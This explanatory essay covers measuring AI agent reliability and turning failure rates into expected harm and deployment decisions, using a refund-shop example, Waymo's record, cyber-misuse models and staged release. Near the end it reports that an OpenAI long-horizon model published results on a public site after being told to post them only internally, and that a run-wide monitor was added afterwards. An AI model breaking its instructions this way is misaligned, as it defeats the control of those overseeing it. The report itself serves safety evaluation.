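Testers use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ.

pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a correct result, such as a program that comes with tests. The refund shop needs pass^k, because a wrong payment has already gone out by the time anyone tries again. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures.

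| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99% | 8% |

To estimate these measures from *N* recorded attempts with *c* successes, let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The unbiased estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)
pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*).

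Five attempts form ten possible pairs. If three of the attempts succeed, both attempts succeed in three of the pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Both fail in only one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it can in effect count the same successful attempt twice.

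The tester should calculate pass^k or pass@k for each task, then average the results over tasks. In the earlier example, where the success rate is 20% on three quarters of the tasks and 80% on the rest, pass^5 is 8.2%, but raising the average success rate of 35% to the fifth power gives 0.5%. Using the average success rate overestimates pass@5, giving 88% when the true value is 75%.

The two measures can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at pass@20 they were almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

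### Long tasks and half-lives

A long task resembles many uses in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability *q* and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *t* steps is *q*ᵗ. The length at which the success rate falls to *s* is therefore

ln *s* / ln *q*,

a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use to argue that small gains in accuracy matter. At 99% per step, an agent completes half of all 69-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes half of all 693-step tasks.

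Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, with the minutes a person would need in place of steps. He proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next minute if it has not failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success at length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h*, the half-life, is METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

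If an agent's hazard is constant, the task length it completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, the length it completes 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

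P(success at length *t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and mostly near 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work, as this calculation for an agent with a 27-hour horizon shows.

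| Assumed hazard | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows these horizons.

### Whether the hazard changes during a task

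A success curve can look as if the hazard falls over the course of a task even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half 10%. The agent completes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 63% at ten steps would give 39% at 20. The runs that survive longest are mostly on the easier tasks, so the average failure rate per step falls even though the agent does not improve. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

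Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising even if the 80% horizon on METR's kind of curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, which undermines the case for a falling hazard.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task of twice the length. In the example, the chance of two successes on a ten-step task is 47%, the same as the chance of one success on a 20-step task. If two successes are more common than one success at twice the length, the hazard must be rising. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and never found clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five models with horizons above 100 minutes. In the newer release,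 they pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten such models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

The test assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao checked this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 in both. The model got those 24 right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when it continued. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the difference. The apparent rise in hazard in METR's data could therefore come from long tasks being harder from the first step.

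Experiments that check every step avoid this problem. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, and fell further when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

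*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks. A constant-hazard curve, which assumes the same chance of failure at every step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was compared with only two simple alternatives. Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. In a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links but 13% of the time with 16, where a constant hazard would have predicted 76%.

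Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. The published figure probably averages separate projections for each model and task, which is a better method than projecting from the overall average.

Newer agents could fail less often if they recover from more of their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and its half-life grows from 69 steps to 693. In 2025, METR read through failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes since GPT-4. All the models in these step-by-step experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the hazard in the strongest agents of 2026.

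### Copies that fail together

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model. The copies share weights and often instructions, so one confusing input or faulty update can affect them all.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 copies of its agent, and each handles one routine request after an update. Each copy has a 1% chance of failing overall. In the middle row of the table, the update has a 0.5% chance of breaking every copy, and otherwise each copy fails independently about 0.5% of the time.

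| Cause of failure | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each copy | 10 | 99.996% | practically zero |
| Half separate, half shared | 10 | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Entirely shared | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number never changes. Sharing the cause makes a morning without failures more likely, but it also makes a mass failure possible. If all copies have the same failure probability *p* on a given morning, and *p* varies from one morning to another, the variance of the number of failures among *n* copies is

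*n* × average of *p*(1 − *p*) + *n*² × variance of *p*.

This is Milletarì and Kundu's formula for repeated attempts at one task, rewritten for a total. The shared part grows with the square of the number of copies. The standard deviations in the table's three rows are about 3, 70 and 100 failures.

Testing many copies on one morning reveals little about shared causes of failure. In the middle case, 1,000 trials after a good update would show about five failures and no sign that a bad update could make many copies fail at once. To estimate that risk, the shop would have to count updates instead of trials. By the rule of three, 300 updates without a mass failure would still be consistent with a 1% chance that the next update causes one.

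Shared causes of failure also make a majority vote among several copies less effective. If three copies failed independently on 12% of disputed requests, the majority would be wrong on 4%. But all three copies receive the same file, and each fails on 33% of requests when the delivery photo is missing and 3% otherwise, so the majority is wrong on 7.8%. If the copies always failed on the same requests, the majority would be wrong as often as a single copy.

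There is some evidence that failures do repeat in this way. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, an article by Toloka, which sells AI evaluation services, looks at tasks that GPT and Claude models pass only some of the time. In about 74% of cases, every failed run got the same field wrong in the same way. Of the tasks that a model had failed every time, it still failed 93% to 99% after an upgrade.

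### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, divide the reliability of agents into four parts:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
- *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, measured by one minus the Brier score.
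- *Safety* depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Across 24 months of model releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to the wording of a request. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

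Part of this lag comes from how the researchers measure reliability. For a task with observed success rate *p*, they score the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. If an agent improves from no successes in five attempts to four, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved agent. Robustness also has little room to rise. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency.

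Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability does not guarantee reliability unless the agent never fails. They point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Failures that stay the same from run to run are easier to find and guard against than failures that change. Comparing pass@k with pass^k supports their argument without relying on their consistency score. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between the two measures for every model, so even the newest agents often fail at tasks they have shown they can do.

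## From failure probability to harm

Many failures do no harm. If the refund agent approves a bad claim, an employee may stop the payment in time, and if nobody does, the shop may lose $50 or $5,000. To get from a failure probability to a yearly loss, an assessor works through five steps: exposure (how often the shop uses the agent), failure, missed detection, consequence and loss.

### The event tree

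Engineers draw this chain as an *event tree*, which starts from one event and splits wherever things can go more than one way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety. A *fault tree* starts from a harmful result and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

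Suppose the agent handles a million requests a year and staff miss 10% of its failures. Of the missed failures, 95% cost $50 each and 5% cost $5,000 each. For simplicity, assume that a failure staff notice costs nothing.

```
1,000,000 requests
├─ 97.9%  handled correctly      979,000    no loss
└─  2.1%  failure                 21,000
    ├─ 90%  noticed in time       18,900    no loss
    └─ 10%  unnoticed              2,100
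        ├─ 95%  small ($50)        1,995    $99,750
        └─  5%  large ($5,000)       105    $525,000
```

The expected loss is $624,750 a year. The 105 large losses account for 84% of it, although they make up only one in 200 failures.

Every percentage in the tree is conditional on the branches above it. The 5%, for example, is the share of large losses among *unnoticed* failures, which may differ from their share among all failures. Suppose only 2% of all failures are large, but staff miss a quarter of those because they involve complicated orders. There would still be 105 large losses a year, but an assessor who used 2% instead of 5% at the bottom of the tree would get an expected loss of $313,000, half the true figure.

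### Safeguards that share a weakness

The shop now adds an AI reviewer, which also misses 10% of failures. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of failures will get past both checks. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(staff miss) × P(reviewer misses | staff miss),

and the second factor equals 10% only if the two checks fail independently.

Suppose both checks rely on the courier's record, and in 5% of failures the record itself is wrong, so neither check can notice. To miss 10% overall, each check must miss 5.3% of the remaining failures. If they miss those independently, the share that gets past both is

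0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053, or 5.3%.

About 1,100 failures a year would go unnoticed, instead of the 210 expected from multiplying the reviewers' miss rates. With the same mix of small and large losses, the expected loss would be $329,000 instead of $62,000. Adding a third reviewer with the same weakness would reduce the share of failures that go unnoticed only to 5.01%, while multiplying the three rates would give 0.1%.

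The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from the operating experience of nuclear power plants that failures with a common cause are a significant reason why safety systems are unavailable.

AI reviewers seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a different kind of reviewer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model specialised for such judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and combining the two kinds brought little gain. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than a weakness the models share, but the data could not separate the two.

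The shop can measure the overlap by planting known failures and running both checks on all of them. Of 200 planted failures, about two would get past both checks if the checks were independent, compared with about 11 for the checks in the example.

### Expected loss and the worst years

An expected loss is an average over all the ways a year could turn out. If the agent's failures were independent, the actual loss would stay close to it. Its standard deviation would be about $51,000, and in 95% of years the loss would be below $710,000. Causes that make many requests fail together, such as a faulty update, can produce far worse years. A simple loss distribution might look like this:

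| Kind of year | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | $0.6 million |
| Fraudsters find a weakness | 7% | $1 million |
| A faulty update goes unnoticed for days | 3% | $10 million |

The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = $0.91 million, less than a tenth of the $10 million loss in the worst kind of year.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount for which the probability that the loss does not exceed it is at least a stated level. The 95% VaR here is $1 million, because the loss is at most $0.6 million in 90% of years and at most $1 million in 97%.

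*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. Those consist of the 3% of years that cost $10 million and another 2% that cost $1 million:

CVaR = (0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 1) / 0.05 = $6.4 million.

If the faulty update cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the CVaR would rise to $60.4 million and the expected loss to $3.6 million. The VaR would still be $1 million, because it marks where the worst 5% of outcomes begins and doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond that point.

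VaR can also understate risk when a company assesses its systems one at a time. If each of two independent agents has a 4% chance of causing a $10 million loss and otherwise causes none, the 95% VaR of each is zero. Together they have a 7.8% chance of causing at least one such loss, so their joint 95% VaR is $10 million. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of two systems together never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. But it depends on the rarest and largest losses, about which the company has the least data.

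### Which input needs more evidence

The $625,000 figure assumes the three percentages in the tree are known, but the shop has only estimated them. Suppose it saw 21 failures in 1,000 trials, its staff missed 10 of 100 planted failures, and 2 of 40 unnoticed failures were large. The uncertainty in each percentage can be represented by a beta distribution. The three distributions are Beta(21, 979), Beta(10, 90) and Beta(2, 38), whose means are the observed 2.1%, 10% and 5%.

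A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws one random value for each input, calculates the expected loss from the tree, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results have a standard deviation of about $444,000, and 95% of them lie between $130,000 and $1.8 million. The chance variation is only $51,000, so most of the shop's uncertainty about next year comes from not knowing the probabilities.

To find the main source of uncertainty, the shop can vary one input at a time while holding the others at their means. It can also calculate how much the range of the overall result would narrow if it had four times as much evidence on one input.

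| Input | Evidence | 95% range of the input | Expected loss if only this input is uncertain | Overall standard deviation with four times the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 21 of 1,000 | 1.3–3.1% | $0.4–0.9 million | $421,000 |
| Share unnoticed | 10 of 100 | 5–17% | $0.3–1.0 million | $402,000 |
| Share of those that are large | 2 of 40 | 0.6–13% | $0.2–1.5 million | $302,000 |

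Running 3,000 more trials of the agent would barely help. Investigating 120 more unnoticed failures would cut the standard deviation by about a third.

Those failures are hard to find, however, because only 0.21% of requests end in one. A random audit would have to cover about 57,000 requests to find 120. Only an expensive order can produce a $5,000 loss, so the shop could do better by auditing expensive orders more often and weighting the results, as in importance sampling.

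The simulation also draws the three inputs independently. If the same faulty grader supplied two of them, both could be too low at once, and the true range would be wider.

### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles that some kinds of harm can be measured directly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's own analysis gives a rate of 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 injury crashes over those miles instead of 1,020. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

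The human benchmark is partly an estimate because police never hear about some injury crashes. Waymo raises the recorded number on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. A comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated also shows 82% fewer without any such correction, so the correction can't explain most of the difference.

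Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it represents current traffic rather than a careful driver. The record also pools many versions of the software, so it could hide a recent change for the worse.

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles would be enough, but only if nobody had died.

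An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers overall. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin, one of the four cities studied, Waymo's cars had a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026 and count only injury crashes, show an 84% reduction.

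All of Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets, since the company has driven few freeway miles, but its most serious trouble of 2026 came on freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, so the earlier corrections had not solved the problem.

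Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026).

The low crash rate and the regulator's decision are compatible. On an event tree, driving into a construction closure is a failure near the top, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the workers are standing. Waymo's analysis counts only events at the bottom of the tree, crashes in which its own car made contact, so a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything adds a mile or two to the record but no crash.

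Even injuries in a rare context would hardly change the average. Suppose 1% of Waymo's miles were on freeways and injury crashes were ten times as common per mile there as on its other roads. The overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.67 + 0.01 × 6.7 = 0.73 per million miles, still 81% below the benchmark. Total miles are almost no help in estimating the risk to road workers. An assessor would have to count the closures the cars encountered and how often they drove into them.

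### Estimating harm from misuse

Waymo can count its crashes. For harm that people might do with the help of an AI model, developers would like an estimate before it happens, and the event tree then has to include the decisions of attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built such models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple fraud to espionage by states. Each model calculates

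expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product over the stages of an attack, each conditional on the stage before. Test results enter the calculation in four steps:

1. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents, published statistics and expert review.
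2. Find the hardest task that an AI model can solve on a security benchmark. The study used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each.
3. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had full use of a model that capable. Each expert gives a best guess, a range, and their confidence in the range.
4. Pick an expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiply. Repeat this many times to get a distribution of expected yearly harm.

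Expert judgement replaces data mainly in the third step, because nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, and attackers don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates for just one kind of attack. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

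Human and simulated experts both assessed only one of the attacks. Their probabilities for it differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

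In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two, the expected harm fell, but this may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. For example, the most likely damage from an attack might be $1 million, while a few enormous cases raise the average to $3 million. An estimator who raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but forgets the enormous cases will get a lower average and conclude that AI makes attacks less harmful.

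The largest increase was for fraud using deceptive messages, a skill that neither benchmark measures. The models also leave out AI safeguards and any response by defenders. Including safeguards would lower the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They suggest that future versions model extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount rather than the average harm.

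To see which factor was most worth researching, they measured how much knowing each factor would shift the distribution of total harm. All four mattered about equally, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from a workshop of 22 experts, including Murray and two of his co-authors, which Jackson and colleagues wrote up. One objection is that such models commonly assume their inputs are independent. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others too. If four inputs are multiplied together and each could be off by a factor of two, the product would typically be off by a factor of four if the errors were independent, but by a factor of 16 if they were all in the same direction. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying the inputs to benchmark scores and by drawing all the values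 from one expert at a time, though a mistake shared by all the experts would remain.

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict have not happened. More detail may add only "a false sense of accuracy". Simulated experts add to the problem because they use a language model to help judge how dangerous language models are. And because any set of scenarios leaves some out, the total may be only a lower bound on the risk, which is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

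Jackson and colleagues still consider the models useful for comparing countermeasures. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which countermeasure would prevent the most. That shared answer is a more modest claim than a dollar figure, and more believable, provided the two models don't rest on the same guesses.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, faced similar limits when they used expected harm to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise to act. Their model multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the current cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. If AI raised cybercrime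 by 10%, the extra harm would be $50 billion based on the estimate, or $1.7 billion based on the reported losses. Anterola and colleagues regard reported losses as a lower bound and describe their other inputs as illustrative.

For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise identifies the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological misuse as the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates. Studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare, expensive and legally constrained, and it is unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

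## Deciding whether and where to deploy

The refund agent saves the shop money on every request it handles and costs it money when it fails. Let *B* be the saving per request, *L* the average loss per failure and *p* the failure probability. The agent should act when its expected loss is below the saving:

*p* × *L* < *B*, or *p* < *B*/*L*.

In the shop's event tree, staff miss 10% of failures and a missed one costs $297.50 on average, so *L* is $29.75. If the agent saves $2 a request, the break-even failure rate is 2/29.75, or 6.7%.

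The average failure rate of 2.1% is well below that, so an owner who knew only the average would automate every request. But the outcome model estimates failure rates of 1% for routine requests and 12% for disputed ones, so the agent should handle the routine requests and an employee should handle the disputed ones. The table shows both plans for a million requests a year.

| The agent handles | Saving | Expected loss | Net gain |
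|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | $2,000,000 | $624,750 | $1,375,250 |
| Routine requests only | $1,800,000 | $267,750 | $1,532,250 |

*Selective operation* means letting a system act in some contexts and not others. The language models that accepted or declined programming contracts faced the same choice. Accepting a contract was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below 50%, because a failure cost as much as a success earned.

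The calculation assumes that employees never make mistakes. If they fail on 8% of disputes, at the same average loss, the agent's extra loss is (0.12 − 0.08) × 29.75 = $1.19 per dispute. That is less than the $2 saving, so the agent should handle disputes too. Larger losses also lower the limit. For an order where the average failure would cost $500, it falls to 0.4%, so even a routine request should go to an employee.

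### Deciding on few trials

The shop never knows *p* exactly. Suppose it wants to add gift-card refunds and has little experience with them. It could compare the 6.7% limit with the fraction of trials that failed, with a one-sided 95% upper bound, or with the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a Beta(1, 1) prior.

| Failures | Fraction failed | Upper bound | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% | 14% |
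| 0 of 20 | 0% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 12% | 5.8% |
| 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Someone using the observed fraction would approve the agent in all four cases, even after five trials. Someone using the upper bound would approve it only in the last case, and someone using the posterior mean would approve it in all but the first. If no trial fails, approval takes at least 44 trials using the upper bound and 13 using the posterior mean (seven with the Jeffreys prior).

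A Bayesian who cares only about expected loss can decide whether to deploy from the posterior mean alone, because the loss is proportional to *p*. The rest of the posterior helps in deciding whether more trials are worth their cost. After 20 trials without a failure, there is still a 23% chance that the true rate is above the limit. If the shop gets 50,000 gift-card requests a year, learning the true rate before deciding would be worth about $15,000 a year on average. So the shop should probably run more trials, even though the mean already favours automation.

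Deciding by the upper bound limits how often a bad system gets approved, but it doesn't include what the shop loses by waiting. This makes sense when a wrong approval would do far more harm than a delay.

Using the observed fraction is riskiest when the shop divides requests into many kinds and automates those that look safe. Suppose there are 100 kinds, the agent fails on 12% of requests of each kind, and the shop runs 20 trials per kind. About 29 kinds will show at most one failure and wrongly pass. If the shop used the posterior mean instead, about eight would pass, and if it used the upper bound, none would.

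### Conformal risk control

The shop can also choose its cut-off directly from records, without trusting the assessor's probabilities. *Conformal risk control* needs a risk score for every request and a set of *calibration data*, which consists of *n* trials that played no part in training the assessor. The agent will act on any request whose score is at most *t*. Let *k*(*t*) be the number of calibration trials that scored at most *t* and failed. The shop chooses the highest *t* for which

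[*k*(*t*) + 1] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the share of requests on which it will tolerate a failure by the agent. With 1,000 calibration trials and α = 1.5%, the threshold can let through up to 14 failures. An assessor that only recognises disputes lets through 9 if the agent handles routine requests and 21 if it handles everything, so the agent gets the routine requests. An assessor with finer scores might let it handle some of the safer disputes as well.

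If the next request comes from the same mix as the 1,000 calibration trials, the method guarantees that it has at most a 1.5% chance of getting through and failing, however bad the scores are. The next request is then equally likely to be any of the 1,001 in the combined set. With the highest threshold that lets through at most 15 failures in that set, the chance that the next request is one of those failures is at most 15/1,001. The shop's threshold can't be higher than this one, because the "+ 1" in the formula already counts the next request as a failure.

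The 1.5% is a share of all requests. If the agent accepts only a tenth of them, it could fail on 15% of those it accepts without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and over all kinds of request, so the failure rate can exceed 1.5% with an unlucky calibration set or on some kinds of request.

For losses in dollars, the largest possible loss replaces the 1 in the formula. If that maximum is $5,000 and the shop tolerates an average loss of 50 cents per request, it would need at least 9,999 calibration trials, even if none of them showed a loss.

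The estimated failure rate holds only if deployment resembles the calibration data. Suppose customers learn that the agent pays routine claims quickly and start wording disputes to look routine. If the assessor mistakes every dispute for a routine request, failures that get through rise from 0.9% to 2.1% of requests, and the shop gets no warning from the method.

### Release in stages

The shop can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by starting small. The agent might first draft decisions for employees to approve, then handle 1% of routine requests alone, then 10%, then all of them. Each stage provides real trials on which to base the next decision. If 1,000 requests produce no double payments, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a next stage of 10,000 requests would produce about 30 double payments, while a stage of 2,000 would produce about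 six.

Under selective operation, employees handle all the disputes, so the log gains no new trials of the agent on them. The shop can still collect such trials by having the agent draft decisions on a sample of disputes before employees settle them.

AI companies release models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research in isolated environments, monitored use inside the company, and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what monitored internal use can reveal. Staff had limited access to a model built to work unaided for very long periods, the one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case it published results on a public site after being told to post them only internally.

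OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it did not report what fraction they caught. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing such incidents, the replay is better evidence about repeats of those failures than about new kinds.

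Early stages of a release may be too short or too unusual to predict later ones. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to subscribers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days of use can reveal common failures but few rare ones, and selected organisations don't use a model the way the public does. OpenAI also limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, which is selective operation based on the user instead of the task.

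Release also changes how people behave. Fraudsters look for weaknesses only once there is money to gain, and satisfied users hand over harder work. Employees may check less carefully as they come to trust the agent. If the refund shop's staff begin to miss 20% of failures instead of 10%, the average loss doubles to $59.50 and the break-even limit falls to 3.4%, even though the agent has not changed.

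### Reassessment during use

A forecast made before deployment can go out of date, but constantly repeating the full assessment may take too much computation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* offers a compromise for a robot that has to reach a goal within 60 seconds. Before setting off, the robot simulates the drive ten times to estimate how likely it is to arrive in time and where it is likely to be at each moment. Every second during the drive, it adds up the probabilities of all positions less likely than the one it observes. A sum near 1 means the robot is about where it expected to be, and a sum near 0 means something is wrong. If the sum falls below a threshold, the robot repeats the simulations from its current position.

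The quick check took 0.003 seconds and the full reassessment 46 seconds. In simulated drives past a rough patch and then a wall, higher thresholds brought the robot's forecasts closer to those it would have made by reassessing at every step, but took more time. This comparison would therefore miss any error in the simulator.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that learns failure probabilities while it works and uses them to choose its routes. Each stretch of path on its map has a travel time and a probability of failure. The planner minimises expected time, including time lost to failures, which amounts to the break-even rule again. If a failure delays the robot by ten minutes, a shortcut that saves 30 seconds is worth taking when its probability of failure is below 5%.

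The robot updates the probability each time it travels a stretch:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds suggested by the observation − starting log-odds.

The observation can be an actual failure or a camera image with features that have led to failures elsewhere, such as a surface without texture. The robot can therefore avoid a bad stretch before failing on it. Rabiee and colleagues compared this method with a planner that only counts past failures on each stretch. On one floor of a building, their robot completed all 20 tasks, while the robot using the other planner completed 80%. With so few tasks the difference could be luck, but in 100 simulated tasks the figures were 97% and 83%.

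The update treats each observation as independent evidence. If the estimate starts at 1%, one image that suggests a 20% chance of failure raises it to 20%, and a second such image raises it to 86%. If both images show the same harmless reflection, the estimate will be too high and the robot will avoid a good path.

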